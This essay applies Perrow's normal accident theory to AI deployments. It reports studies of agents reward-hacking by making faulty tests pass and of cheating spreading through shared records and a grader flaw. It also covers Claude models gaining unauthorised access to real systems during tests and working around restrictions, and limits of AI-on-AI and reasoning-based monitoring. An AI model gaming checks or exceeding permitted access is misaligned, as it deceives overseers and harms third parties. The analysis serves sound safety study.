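# Perrow's checklists for complex and tightly coupled systems, applied to AI

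## What Perrow's two tables are for

Normal accident theory is an account of why some technologies have serious accidents despite good equipment and careful staff. The American sociologist Charles Perrow set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued in 1999), a book about nuclear power, chemical plants, aviation, shipping, dams and other risky industries. He attributed these accidents to the way a system's parts connect, and he drew up two tables to help people judge those connections. One lists eight features that separate complex systems from linear ones, and the other lists six that separate tightly coupled systems from loosely coupled ones. An observer can look for these features before anything has gone wrong. Writers on AI have borrowed the theory, especially for military uses. *Machine Failing*, an article on software in military accidents, quotes one expert on AI governance who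 expects the problem to be "particularly acute in military AI applications".

### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from a single accident. On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes it as the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, although the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

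The Three Mile Island accident began just after four in the morning, some distance from the reactor. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, probably because water had leaked into the air lines that worked the valves of a purifying unit. Steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so the plant needed another supply of water at once. Three emergency pumps started automatically, but two valves downstream of them were closed. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that showed the valves were closed, and eight minutes passed before anyone noticed.

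Meanwhile, heat and pressure built up in the reactor's own cooling circuit. A relief valve opened to let the pressure out, and the control rods dropped and stopped the chain reaction. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the valve's light in the control room showed only that the signal to close had been sent, so the operators believed the valve was shut. Coolant drained through it for two hours and twenty-two minutes.

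The operators then cut the emergency injection of water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor directly, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank attached to the cooling circuit. That level was rising because steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water into the tank. The operators had learned in training to fear a completely full tank, which has no cushion of steam left to absorb shocks. The Commission concluded that if they had not cut the injection, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

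Another clue was the hot drain pipe below the relief valve, but a valve there had been leaking for some time and the operators were used to a hot pipe. Over 100 alarms went off in the early stages. The operators could not silence the unimportant ones, and the printer that logged them fell more than an hour behind. Each sign had an ordinary explanation. Perrow counts four failures in his later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal* (2001). Three of them had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any one of the four on its own.

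In what Perrow calls a *system accident*, or normal accident, several failures interact in a way that designers and operators did not anticipate. In a *component failure accident*, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow an anticipated path. Both kinds can involve several failures, so they differ in whether anyone anticipated how the failures would interact.

Two properties of a system make the first kind possible. *Interactive complexity* is the degree to which parts can affect one another outside the planned sequence, in ways that are unexpected or hard to see. Its opposite is linear interaction, which runs in an expected, visible order, as on an assembly line. *Tight coupling* is the absence of slack between parts, so that what happens in one directly affects the next. For example, a reactor core keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and operators cannot pause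 it while they think. In a loosely coupled system, slack, delays or alternatives let one part fail without immediately disturbing the others.

Three Mile Island may not have been quite as unforeseeable as the definition requires, because several people elsewhere had already understood a large part of the combination of failures. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. As at Three Mile Island, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the injection of water. The plant was running at only 9 percent power and came to no serious harm. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in a memorandum that at full power the core might well have been uncovered, and an NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised much the same problem. None of these warnings reached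 the operators at Three Mile Island, who did not understand what was happening during the accident.

### The interaction/coupling chart

Perrow placed industries on a chart with complexity along one axis and coupling along the other. One industry from each quadrant gives the idea:

| | Mostly linear interactions | More complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Rail transport | Nuclear plants |
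| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing | Universities |

A railway has little slack, since a train cannot steer around an obstacle and needs a long distance to stop, but its staff can generally see a collision coming. Interactions on most production lines are just as easy to see, and half-finished goods can wait while somebody repairs a machine. A university has many unexpected interactions, some of them welcome, but it copes easily because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher, or delay or withdraw a bad decision. A nuclear plant has unexpected interactions too, and less slack than a railway.

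These positions are matters of degree. Perrow writes that linear interactions predominate in every system and that even complex systems have only a few complex interactions. *Book Review Normal Accidents*, an Ohio University course review of the 1984 edition, puts the share of linear interactions at perhaps 90 percent in complex systems and 99 percent in linear ones. Perrow also doesn't use "complex" to mean technically advanced, and he counts the production of F-16 fighter planes as linear.

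Perrow uses the chart to identify systems that society should abandon, scale back sharply, or redesign to be more linear and more loosely coupled. These are the complex and tightly coupled systems that could also kill hundreds of people in a single accident. Such drastic decisions need a stronger basis than the chart provides, given how he made it. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) quotes at length a footnote in which Perrow admits that he may have inferred some positions from a rough idea of how often each industry had system accidents. To the extent that he did, the chart cannot also be evidence that complexity and coupling cause those accidents. The tables are less open to this problem because an assessor can apply them to a system with no accident record, though critics doubt that anyone can measure the properties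 they list.

### Why better management is not enough

Perrow argues that careful operation cannot be relied on to prevent accidents like Three Mile Island, because everything in a system can fail: the design, the equipment, the procedures, the operators, the supplies and the surroundings. Engineers respond by adding backups and alarms, but these can also fail, and they create more connections between parts. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke loose, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. Some combinations of failures will therefore get past the safeguards, and the staff will have to deal with them as they arise.

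Complex interactions and tight coupling require opposite kinds of control. When interactions are complex, only the people close to the machinery have much chance of working out what a strange set of small failures means, so they need the freedom to depart from the manual. When coupling is tight, events move too fast for local experiment, and what one operator does immediately changes the situation for the next. Only the top of the organisation can see the whole system, so it needs central control and instant compliance with rules set in advance.

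In three quadrants this causes little difficulty. A railway can centralise, because its managers can foresee most of what might go wrong and write rules for it. A university can let its departments decide, and a factory can do either. A nuclear plant needs centralised and decentralised control at the same time, from the same people. Perrow recalls going over this problem endlessly. The need for both was clear, but "we could not find a way to have both".

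Three Mile Island illustrates both sides. The operators who throttled the water supply promptly followed their training, as central control requires, but the rule was wrong for the situation. By Perrow's account, someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had the insight that saved the rest of the core. But a plant where every shift felt free to disregard the manual would presumably have other accidents.

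### Are the accidents inevitable?

Perrow calls system accidents "normal" because the potential for them is built into the system. He illustrates this sense of the word by writing, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He says explicitly that "normal" is not a statement of frequency, and he regards these accidents as rare.

This makes the claim harder to refute, and it also makes it weaker than it sounds. Suppose a certain design of plant has one system accident per thousand years of operation, and each plant runs for forty years. Any given plant then has about a 4 percent chance of ever having one, and most plants will close before their "inevitable" accident arrives. A hundred such plants should expect four between them. Inevitability in this sense is a property of a large fleet or a long period, and the owner of a single plant might reasonably shrug at it. The Commission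 reasoned about the fleet when it looked back at a federal reactor safety study of 1974. On that study's figures, it concluded, the country should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island within the 400-odd reactor-years it had accumulated. (Perrow took the same study to show that its methods made core melts look virtually impossible.)

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other organisational researchers were more optimistic than Perrow. They studied organisations that did hazardous work with few disasters, such as aircraft carriers and American air traffic control, and called them high-reliability organisations. They argued that these organisations put safety first, know their technology thoroughly, learn from small errors, and shift authority up or down as the situation requires. Shifting authority in this way, if it works, directly answers Perrow's dilemma.

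But these may be the wrong organisations to study. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened its coupling by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting the handovers between them and keeping aircraft well apart. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. The high-reliability researchers themselves describe staff who know almost everything technical about their work, which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity. If that is right, we can learn little from these organisations' good safety records about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.

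The same three engineers nonetheless think Perrow is too pessimistic. They argue that he considers only one way to make a system safer, redundancy, and they agree with him that it adds complexity. But engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, decouple parts, install interlocks or remove unnecessary complexity. And they can limit the damage without foreseeing the cause, as shipbuilders do by providing lifeboats.

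This is a slightly unfair account of Perrow's whole position. He recommends redesign himself, and he concedes in *Accidents, Normal* that almost all the systems that began in the complex and tightly coupled quadrant have become more linear or looser. The disagreement seems to be about whether anyone will accept lower efficiency for a more forgiving design. Perrow notes that Canada's reactors are reportedly more forgiving than American ones and far less efficient, and he expects owners under competitive pressure to choose efficiency. Dulac and colleagues treat the choice as a tradeoff, which raises moral and political questions that engineers cannot settle alone. On either view, the accident is inevitable only if the design stays the same.

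Leveson and colleagues also object that accident rates do not match the chart. Nuclear weapons, high on both axes, have never detonated by accident, while mining, much lower on the chart, has always been dangerous. But Perrow claims to predict the kind of accident, not the total number, and he expects mines to have plenty of component failure accidents. Leveson and colleagues also cite the high accident rates of oil refineries and chemical plants. This example works only if these count as ordinary manufacturing, and Perrow put chemical plants in the complex and tightly coupled quadrant.

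### Accidents that do not qualify

Even in that quadrant, most accidents are ordinary. American nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year, according to the Ohio University review. Perrow estimated that a tenth of these described accidents and that 5 to 10 percent of those accidents were system accidents, which comes to 15 to 30 a year.

Perrow was equally strict about famous disasters. He disagreed with MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), a review of the reissued book, which treats Bhopal, Chernobyl, the space shuttle Challenger and the oil tanker Exxon Valdez as perfect confirmation of his warnings. He wrote in 2001 that none of the four was truly a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes in every case. In the purest system accident, nobody does anything seriously wrong. By that standard, even Three Mile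 Island is an imperfect example, since Perrow thought the company had not tried very hard to prevent accidents.

The failure of a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991 shows that an accident in a complex, fast-moving system can still be a component failure accident. The US General Accounting Office traced the cause in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second and lost a little precision whenever it converted the count for a calculation. The error grew steadily while the computer ran. After eight hours, the radar was looking for an incoming missile 55 metres from the correct place. After twenty hours, the error was 137 metres, enough to miss the target altogether. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours and was off by 687 metres. It never engaged the Scud missile that hit a barracks and killed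 28 American soldiers.

The Army had known about the drift since 11 February, when Israeli users reported it. Programmers released corrected software on the 16th, but it didn't reach Dhahran until the 26th, the day after the attack. On the 21st the Patriot office had warned users against "very long run times" without saying how long that was, because officials assumed that nobody would leave a battery on that long. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock.

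*Machine Failing* concludes that the Dhahran failure was not a normal accident, despite the tight coupling and complexity, because specialists understood the cause and had a fix. That seems right, but the reason needs some care, since specialists had also understood much of what later happened at Three Mile Island. The two accidents differ more clearly in how their failures were linked. At Dhahran a single error grew linearly, and anyone with the Israeli data could have extended the line to the twenty-hour limit, though the Army did not. At Three Mile Island a stuck valve, a misleading light and a sound rule about full tanks combined to make an emptying reactor look full.

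## The markers of complex interaction, read on AI systems

Perrow's table of complex and linear systems lists conditions under which one part can affect another outside the planned sequence. His definition, as quoted in HiddenCove's *When Accidents Are Normal*, covers interactions "either by design or not by design". Designers deliberately added some of the connections that surprise operators, and everyone then forgot about them.

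Perrow's full list has ten markers. He shortens it to the eight features mentioned earlier by combining closely spaced equipment and adjacent steps into proximity, and poor isolation and specialised staff into interconnected subsystems.

| Complex system | Linear system | Nearest equivalent in an AI deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar or unintended feedback loops | Few such loops | Agents that read one another's earlier output |
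| Many control parameters that may interact | Few, direct and separate controls | Instructions, permissions and labels that change one another's effects |
| Indirect or inferred information | Direct readings | Staff who judge a model by its written reasoning |
| Limited understanding of some processes | Extensive understanding of all processes | Behaviour that comes out of training and that nobody can derive |
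| Specialised staff who miss interdependencies | Less specialised staff | Different companies for the model, the tools and the tests |
| Closely spaced equipment | Equipment spread out | None that fits well; shared files and networks come closest |
| Adjacent production steps | Separated steps | One long conversation that runs from task to task |
| Many common-mode connections | Only power and surroundings in common | One model or prompt behind many agents |
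| Failed parts hard to isolate | Failed parts easy to isolate | Bad output that stays in a shared memory |
| Limited substitution of supplies and materials | Extensive substitution | Few alternatives to a particular model or chip |

Substitution also appears in the coupling table, where it has more to do with slack than with surprise.

### Complexity is not a count of parts

Perrow warns against inferring complexity from size. A complex system need not have many components, many stages of production or advanced technology. Large AI models have up to trillions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but that count alone does not make them complex in his sense. These parameters are different from the control parameters in the table, which are the settings an operator can change.

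*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows why the warning applies to AI agents. In 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid kept the models fixed and changed what surrounded them. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade code written to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the wrong test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

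When agents running gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of what each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

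The number of parameters was the same in every case, so it cannot explain the difference. An assessor has to apply the table to the whole deployment, meaning the model with its tools, instructions, records and people. Size may still matter indirectly, since larger models tend to be more capable and people presumably give more capable models more access.

### Feedback loops and interacting controls

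The 1993 accident on China Eastern Airlines Flight 583 illustrates the feedback marker. Someone in the cockpit accidentally moved the handle that extends the wing flaps and slats while the aircraft was cruising. Each correction then changed the conditions for the next one, and HiddenCove describes how the aerodynamics, the automation and the crew's reading of the situation combined to produce violent oscillations.

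Vaid's shared record is a loop of this sort, because one round's output becomes the next round's input. To see how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted agent began cheating to 30 percent three rounds later. The rate was 44 percent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 percent among the rest.

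But the loop did not carry over when the networks moved to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The effect also depended heavily on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the wrong test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. How often such loops start in ordinary use is still unknown.

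Less controlled evidence suggests that they can start unaided. The technology site tbreak reports on a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents tried to prove mathematical statements and shared a library of results. After 37 genuine solutions, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and its trick helped get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents audited the fake solutions, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no tools to stop the spread.

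A feedback loop can be hard to tell from a shared cause. In an incident with OpenAI agents, bad behaviour seemed to spread through a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem by planting the same cheat in some records and leaving others empty.

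The control parameters marker covers settings whose effects depend on one another. On Aeroflot Flight 593 in 1994, slight pressure on the control yoke disengaged the autopilot from the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, but left it controlling everything else. The crew missed the only sign of this, a subtle alert, and their other cues contradicted one another as the aircraft rolled.

The settings of an AI deployment are mostly sentences and labels, and these interact too. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule. After the warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82 percent when it was labelled "accepted". The warning's location also mattered, since a warning in the team chat cut cheating sharply on an unlabelled record, while an honest agent's note inside an accepted record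 made almost no difference. An operator who had tested the warning on unlabelled work would have greatly overestimated its effect on accepted work.

### Indirect information and limited understanding

At Three Mile Island, the operators thought a light showed the position of a valve, when it showed only the signal sent to the valve. Perrow gives another case of indirect information, from the start-up of a reformer, a furnace-like unit in a chemical plant. The procedure was based on the assumption that reducing the fuel gas pressure would change the exit temperature. Over part of the range it didn't, because surplus fuel passed through unburned. Operators who watched only the temperature could easily misjudge the pressure, and nobody at the plant understood this until after the accident.

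People who supervise AI models are in a similar position when they rely on written reasoning, the text that many models produce on the way to an answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, expects this text to become less informative. Models seem to be doing more of their work without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

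The team's answer is to inspect activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it works. This reading is indirect because people need help to interpret the numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and a second copy to turn the description back into activations. Training rewarded the pair for recovering the original numbers, but did not directly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful.

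The descriptions nonetheless became more informative as training continued. During tests of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which the model treated its situation as a test without writing that it was one, and the researchers corroborated these cases with independent methods. The tool is therefore useful as a second instrument, but its readings are still inferred, and an operator would want to know when they are wrong.

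Limited understanding is a separate marker, which Perrow associates with processes that transform materials instead of assembling them. In many of these, he writes, "we generally know what works, but sometimes do not know why". Training a model fits that description well, because engineers choose the data and the method but can't trace step by step how the process produces the model's behaviour.

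Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full account of the mechanisms inside models. Lindsey writes that over the past year it has moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). These decisions were about priorities and were partly driven by an urgent need to investigate misbehaviour, so they don't prove that a full account is impossible, but neither team is planning as if one were close.

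Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, is far more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he disputes the long-held view that neurons, the units of a network, each mix unrelated concepts, and argues that the field misread its best-known examples. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron responses have one main job and that only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. He also trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible, which is one more reason not to infer complexity from a parameter count.

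Others doubt that this amounts to much understanding. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. The two figures may not conflict as much as they appear to. An engineer could name every valve on the reformer and still not know what surplus fuel does at high pressure. Perrow's marker concerns that second kind of knowledge, and on that point the evidence still puts AI models on the complex side.

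What knowledge exists is often spread among specialists. HiddenCove gives the example of pharmaceutical supply chains, where finding out which software version was running, or who last changed a setting, can mean piecing together records from several organisations. In an AI deployment, one company commonly makes the model, another makes the tools and a third runs the system. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had compromised the systems of three real organisations during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

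AI agents' broad knowledge does not necessarily weaken this marker. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies what the company's most advanced models can do, credits agents with broader knowledge than any person. But an agent can only work with the files and messages it receives, so it can't learn from broad training alone how the rest of a deployment fits together.

### Proximity, shared parts and backups

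Of Perrow's markers, closely spaced equipment applies least well to AI systems. He illustrates it with the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room and then past a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. Nobody had designed the cargo and the engines to interact, but they did because they were close together.

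Two programs on neighbouring machines may have nothing to do with each other, so the nearest software equivalent of physical proximity is shared access, meaning which parts can read or change the same files, messages and networks. Perrow's reason for the marker still applies, but access is harder to inspect than physical layout. An inspector can see on a ship's plan that a tank adjoins a pump room, whereas a stray network connection may be invisible until something uses it.

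Adjacent production steps are easier to apply to AI. Many chemical plants use the heat from one step to run the next, so a disturbance in the first reaches the second. For an AI agent, two tasks are adjacent when they share a conversation. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent, so separating the steps removed most of the effect.

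A common-mode connection is a part or supply that serves several others, so its failure disturbs them all at once. Linear systems have few of these, mainly the power supply and the surroundings. Agents in a deployment may share a model, a supplier and a set of instructions. Vaid traced much of the first-round cheating in teams to one true and apparently harmless sentence, which affected every agent that received it. It stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive it.

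Perrow objects that backups add connections between parts, and this objection applies especially to common-mode failures. He draws on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who concluded that the potential for such failures is "the result of adding complexity to system designs". Engineers often add that complexity to prevent common-mode failures, and when it creates new ones, they propose still more components.

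The argument applies directly to an AI model that checks the work of a similar model. Suppose that a model writes a certain dangerous flaw into 1 program in 100, and that its reviewer overlooks 1 flaw in 100. If the two errors are independent, 1 program in 10,000 goes out with the flaw. Now suppose that in a tenth of the cases where the writer errs, the reviewer has the same blind spot and is certain to miss the flaw. The rate becomes

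0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0011,

or 11 programs in 10,000. A second reviewer with the same blind spot brings this down only to about 10.

Vaid's results on this point are more favourable than the argument would suggest. In one experiment, a gpt-5.6-luna reviewer read code submitted by gpt-5.6-luna agents and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But this was probably an easy case for a similar reviewer, because the cheats broke an explicit rule and the reviewer had no problem of its own to solve. A security hole that neither the agent nor the reviewer recognised would be a harder test, and there their shared training could matter a great deal.

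Perrow's general objection to safeguards fits the experiments more closely. The automatic check in Vaid's teams was meant to keep out bad code, but its "accepted" label made agents much more likely to copy the cheats it let through.

### Failed parts that stay connected

On the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, someone had tied open an important fire door and an escaping crew member did not close it, so the crew could not isolate the part that had failed. Vaid's reviewer left a failure connected in much the same way, because a rejected cheat stayed in the shared record. Of the 172 agents that saw a rejected cheat, 59 (34 percent) cheated. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because the same model cheated at rates of 33 and 44 percent in two other experiments with nothing in the record. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that showed agents an identical cheat and varied only its label. Most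 agents copied the cheat when it was labelled "rejected". A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. Vaid suggests deleting rejected cheats from the record, which nobody had tested.

The security tests mentioned above involved a larger failure of isolation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four tests came from one evaluation partner, which made that partner a common-mode connection. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. The models ran without the safeguards of the released versions, as is standard in such tests.

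Finding the incidents was difficult too. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that also had internet access, so an incident from January 2026 came to light only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Recovering every known case is reassuring, but four cases are a small test, and they cannot reveal a blind spot shared by the Claude that reviewed the transcripts and the Claude that acted in them.

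These may have been system accidents, because several things had to go wrong together and the false assurance about the simulation interacted with the models' behaviour in a way that the people who wrote it may not have foreseen. The assurance would have been true and harmless in an isolated environment, but on the open internet it gave the models a reason to treat real organisations as part of an exercise. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence to the contrary.

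Anthropic has changed its diagnosis of the cyber incidents. In July, it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", as noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* recounts. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently.

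On the present evidence, these incidents look more like component failure accidents. Testers isolate a model that is practising break-ins because it might otherwise break into something real, so the harm followed the path that the isolation was meant to block. Anthropic had also described both faults in earlier reports on its models. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, no hidden connection was needed for Claude Mythos 5 to take unauthorised actions on the live internet, since the testers had deliberately given it access.

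## The markers of tight coupling, read on AI systems

Perrow's second table covers how a failure spreads and what people can do to stop it. He defines tight coupling as "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (*Normal Accidents*, p. 89, quoted by HiddenCove). The reader's notes *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* place the table on page 96 of the 1999 edition. Perrow reprinted it in *Accidents, Normal* with almost the same wording.

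| Tight coupling (Perrow's wording) | Loose coupling (Perrow's wording) | What to look for in an AI deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Delays in processing not possible | Processing delays possible | Whether the work can wait while someone checks it |
| Invariant sequences | Order of sequences can be changed | Whether agents run in a fixed pipeline |
| Only one method to achieve goal | Alternative methods available | Other routes when a tool or a model fails |
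| Little slack possible in supplies, equipment, personnel | Slack in resources possible | Spare computing capacity, and staff with time to read what agents produce |
| Buffers and redundancies are designed-in, deliberate | Buffers and redundancies fortuitously available | Spending limits and undo functions, or a colleague who happens to notice |
| Substitutions of supplies, equipment, personnel limited and designed-in | Substitutions fortuitously available | A second model, or people who can still do the work by hand |

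### Reading the markers

An operator can usually stop an AI model between two steps and restart it the next day without damage, whereas a reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown. Whether a deployment can tolerate delay therefore depends mostly on what surrounds the model. An agent that drafts a report can wait overnight for an answer, but one that trades shares or defends a network often can't, because prices keep changing and intruders keep acting.

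Agents also look loosely coupled in the order of their work, since many choose their own steps and can go back to an earlier one. An organisation removes this freedom when it connects agents in a pipeline where each one starts as soon as the previous one finishes.

Alternative methods are a harder marker to interpret. Perrow counts them as a sign of loose coupling because people can still reach the goal when one route fails. But in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The ability that lets an agent recover from a broken tool also lets it get past a safeguard, so a "loose" reading on this marker is probably not very reassuring.

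The people who review the work often have the least slack. If ten agents each submit a change every half hour, a single reviewer has three minutes for each one. Adding agents shortens that time, which tightens the coupling even if each agent works as before.

In the rows on buffers and substitutes, Perrow puts deliberate safeguards in the tight column because a tightly coupled system leaves little room to improvise. People must rely mainly on what the designers thought of in advance, such as a nuclear plant's emergency coolant pumps. The safeguards themselves don't make the system tighter. Improvisation sometimes works even in a tightly coupled system. At Three Mile Island, the staff kept coolant moving with two pumps not designed to cool the core. One soon failed, but the other ran for days, until the coolant could circulate naturally.

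Perrow also warns that designers of loosely coupled systems tend to count on such luck and leave out obvious safety devices. An AI deployment fits that description if it has no spending limit and no way to undo an action, and its owners trust that somebody would notice a problem.

### Speed and the wait for people

In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018), Matthijs Maas, a researcher in international law, made an early case that AI systems are tightly coupled. He argued that many of them make and carry out decisions so fast that they are arguably more tightly coupled than older accident-prone systems such as nuclear reactors. He was thinking of high-frequency trading, cyberspace, battlefields and large networks of connected devices. Errors in these settings are hard to detect and stop in time, so a person who monitors the system and can step in may offer little protection.

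Speed is not one of Perrow's markers. He counts dams as tightly coupled because nobody can isolate a failing part before it brings down others, however slowly the trouble began. Speed matters when it leaves people too little time to intervene. In the Google DeepMind study that tbreak described, the grader passed a problem about every 48 seconds once the trick had spread, and someone who checked the shared library once an hour could have missed the whole episode. If the library had paused after every ten solutions for a person to review them, the same agents would have been much more loosely coupled at the same speed.

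Maas made an exception for decisions that move at the pace of human organisations. An algorithm may advise a court on sentencing, but its output changes nothing until people act on it. Some of these decisions are not urgent, so officials have time to spot errors or test the results for statistical discrepancies. Maas regarded the human in such cases as a basic feature of the arrangement, not a safety measure that hinders its performance. But he added that human organisations set the pace only "for now".

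AI agents have since removed this wait in many places where they can act through software. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, an essay that applies Perrow's framework to AI, predicted that different algorithms would interact directly as they became more common. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) gives the example of a new employee, for whom one agent handles the hiring, another sets up computer access and a third arranges the payroll. Direct contact between the agents saves companies time, but it also removes the points where a person would have passed the request along.

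In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam. There was no effective delay before the tip was sent, but the recipient could still decide whether it deserved attention. That protection disappears when the recipient is also software that acts at once, such as a trading platform. In sentencing, Maas's own example, the decision still waits for a judge. It is unclear how many deployments fall between these cases.

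A pause for human approval can also do little good. Maas points to the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Gulf War. Their operators were nominally in control, but they trusted the system and authorised incorrect requests out of habit. An approval step loosens the coupling only if the person has the time and information to refuse.

### Errors that agents pass on

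An error can spread far when agents work without people in between. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute in Australia consider "governed" systems, in which one organisation controls how all the agents are set up. They note that a language model may do expert work on one task and fail at an apparently simpler one, so even a trusted agent can make a serious mistake. The next agent typically treats the mistake as a valid premise for its own work, where a human colleague might have questioned it.

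Their example is an imaginary manufacturer with four agents. The forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a bar chart as 105,000. The procurement agent places rush orders for the larger number. The planning agent rearranges the factory and books overtime, and the logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouses in three states. By the time managers notice, the company has committed millions.

The error is harder to catch here than in a simple chain because the planning agent receives both the forecast and a confirmation that the materials are on their way. The two appear to agree, but the confirmation exists only because of the forecast. If each of the three later agents had an independent 50 percent chance of questioning the number, the error would get past all of them one time in eight. If the chance were 5 percent, it would get through about 86 percent of the time, and false confirmation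 could push the figure higher. Even if the logistics agent caught the error, it would be too late to prevent the rush orders.

In another scenario from the same report, an agent that manages the grid reports after a power cut that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger but still fragile. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes this to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. Thousands of them switch on appliances and overload the substation. The announcement couples the two agents to a physical system that cannot be paused while someone corrects the mistake.

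These are illustrations, not measurements. The claim that agents accept flawed input uncritically dates from July 2025 and is now too general, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in every one of Vaid's cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But a company can loosen the coupling without predicting the next error. If the manufacturer held back any order several times larger than the previous quarter's, it would catch the tenfold mistake whether a misread chart or a typing error caused it.

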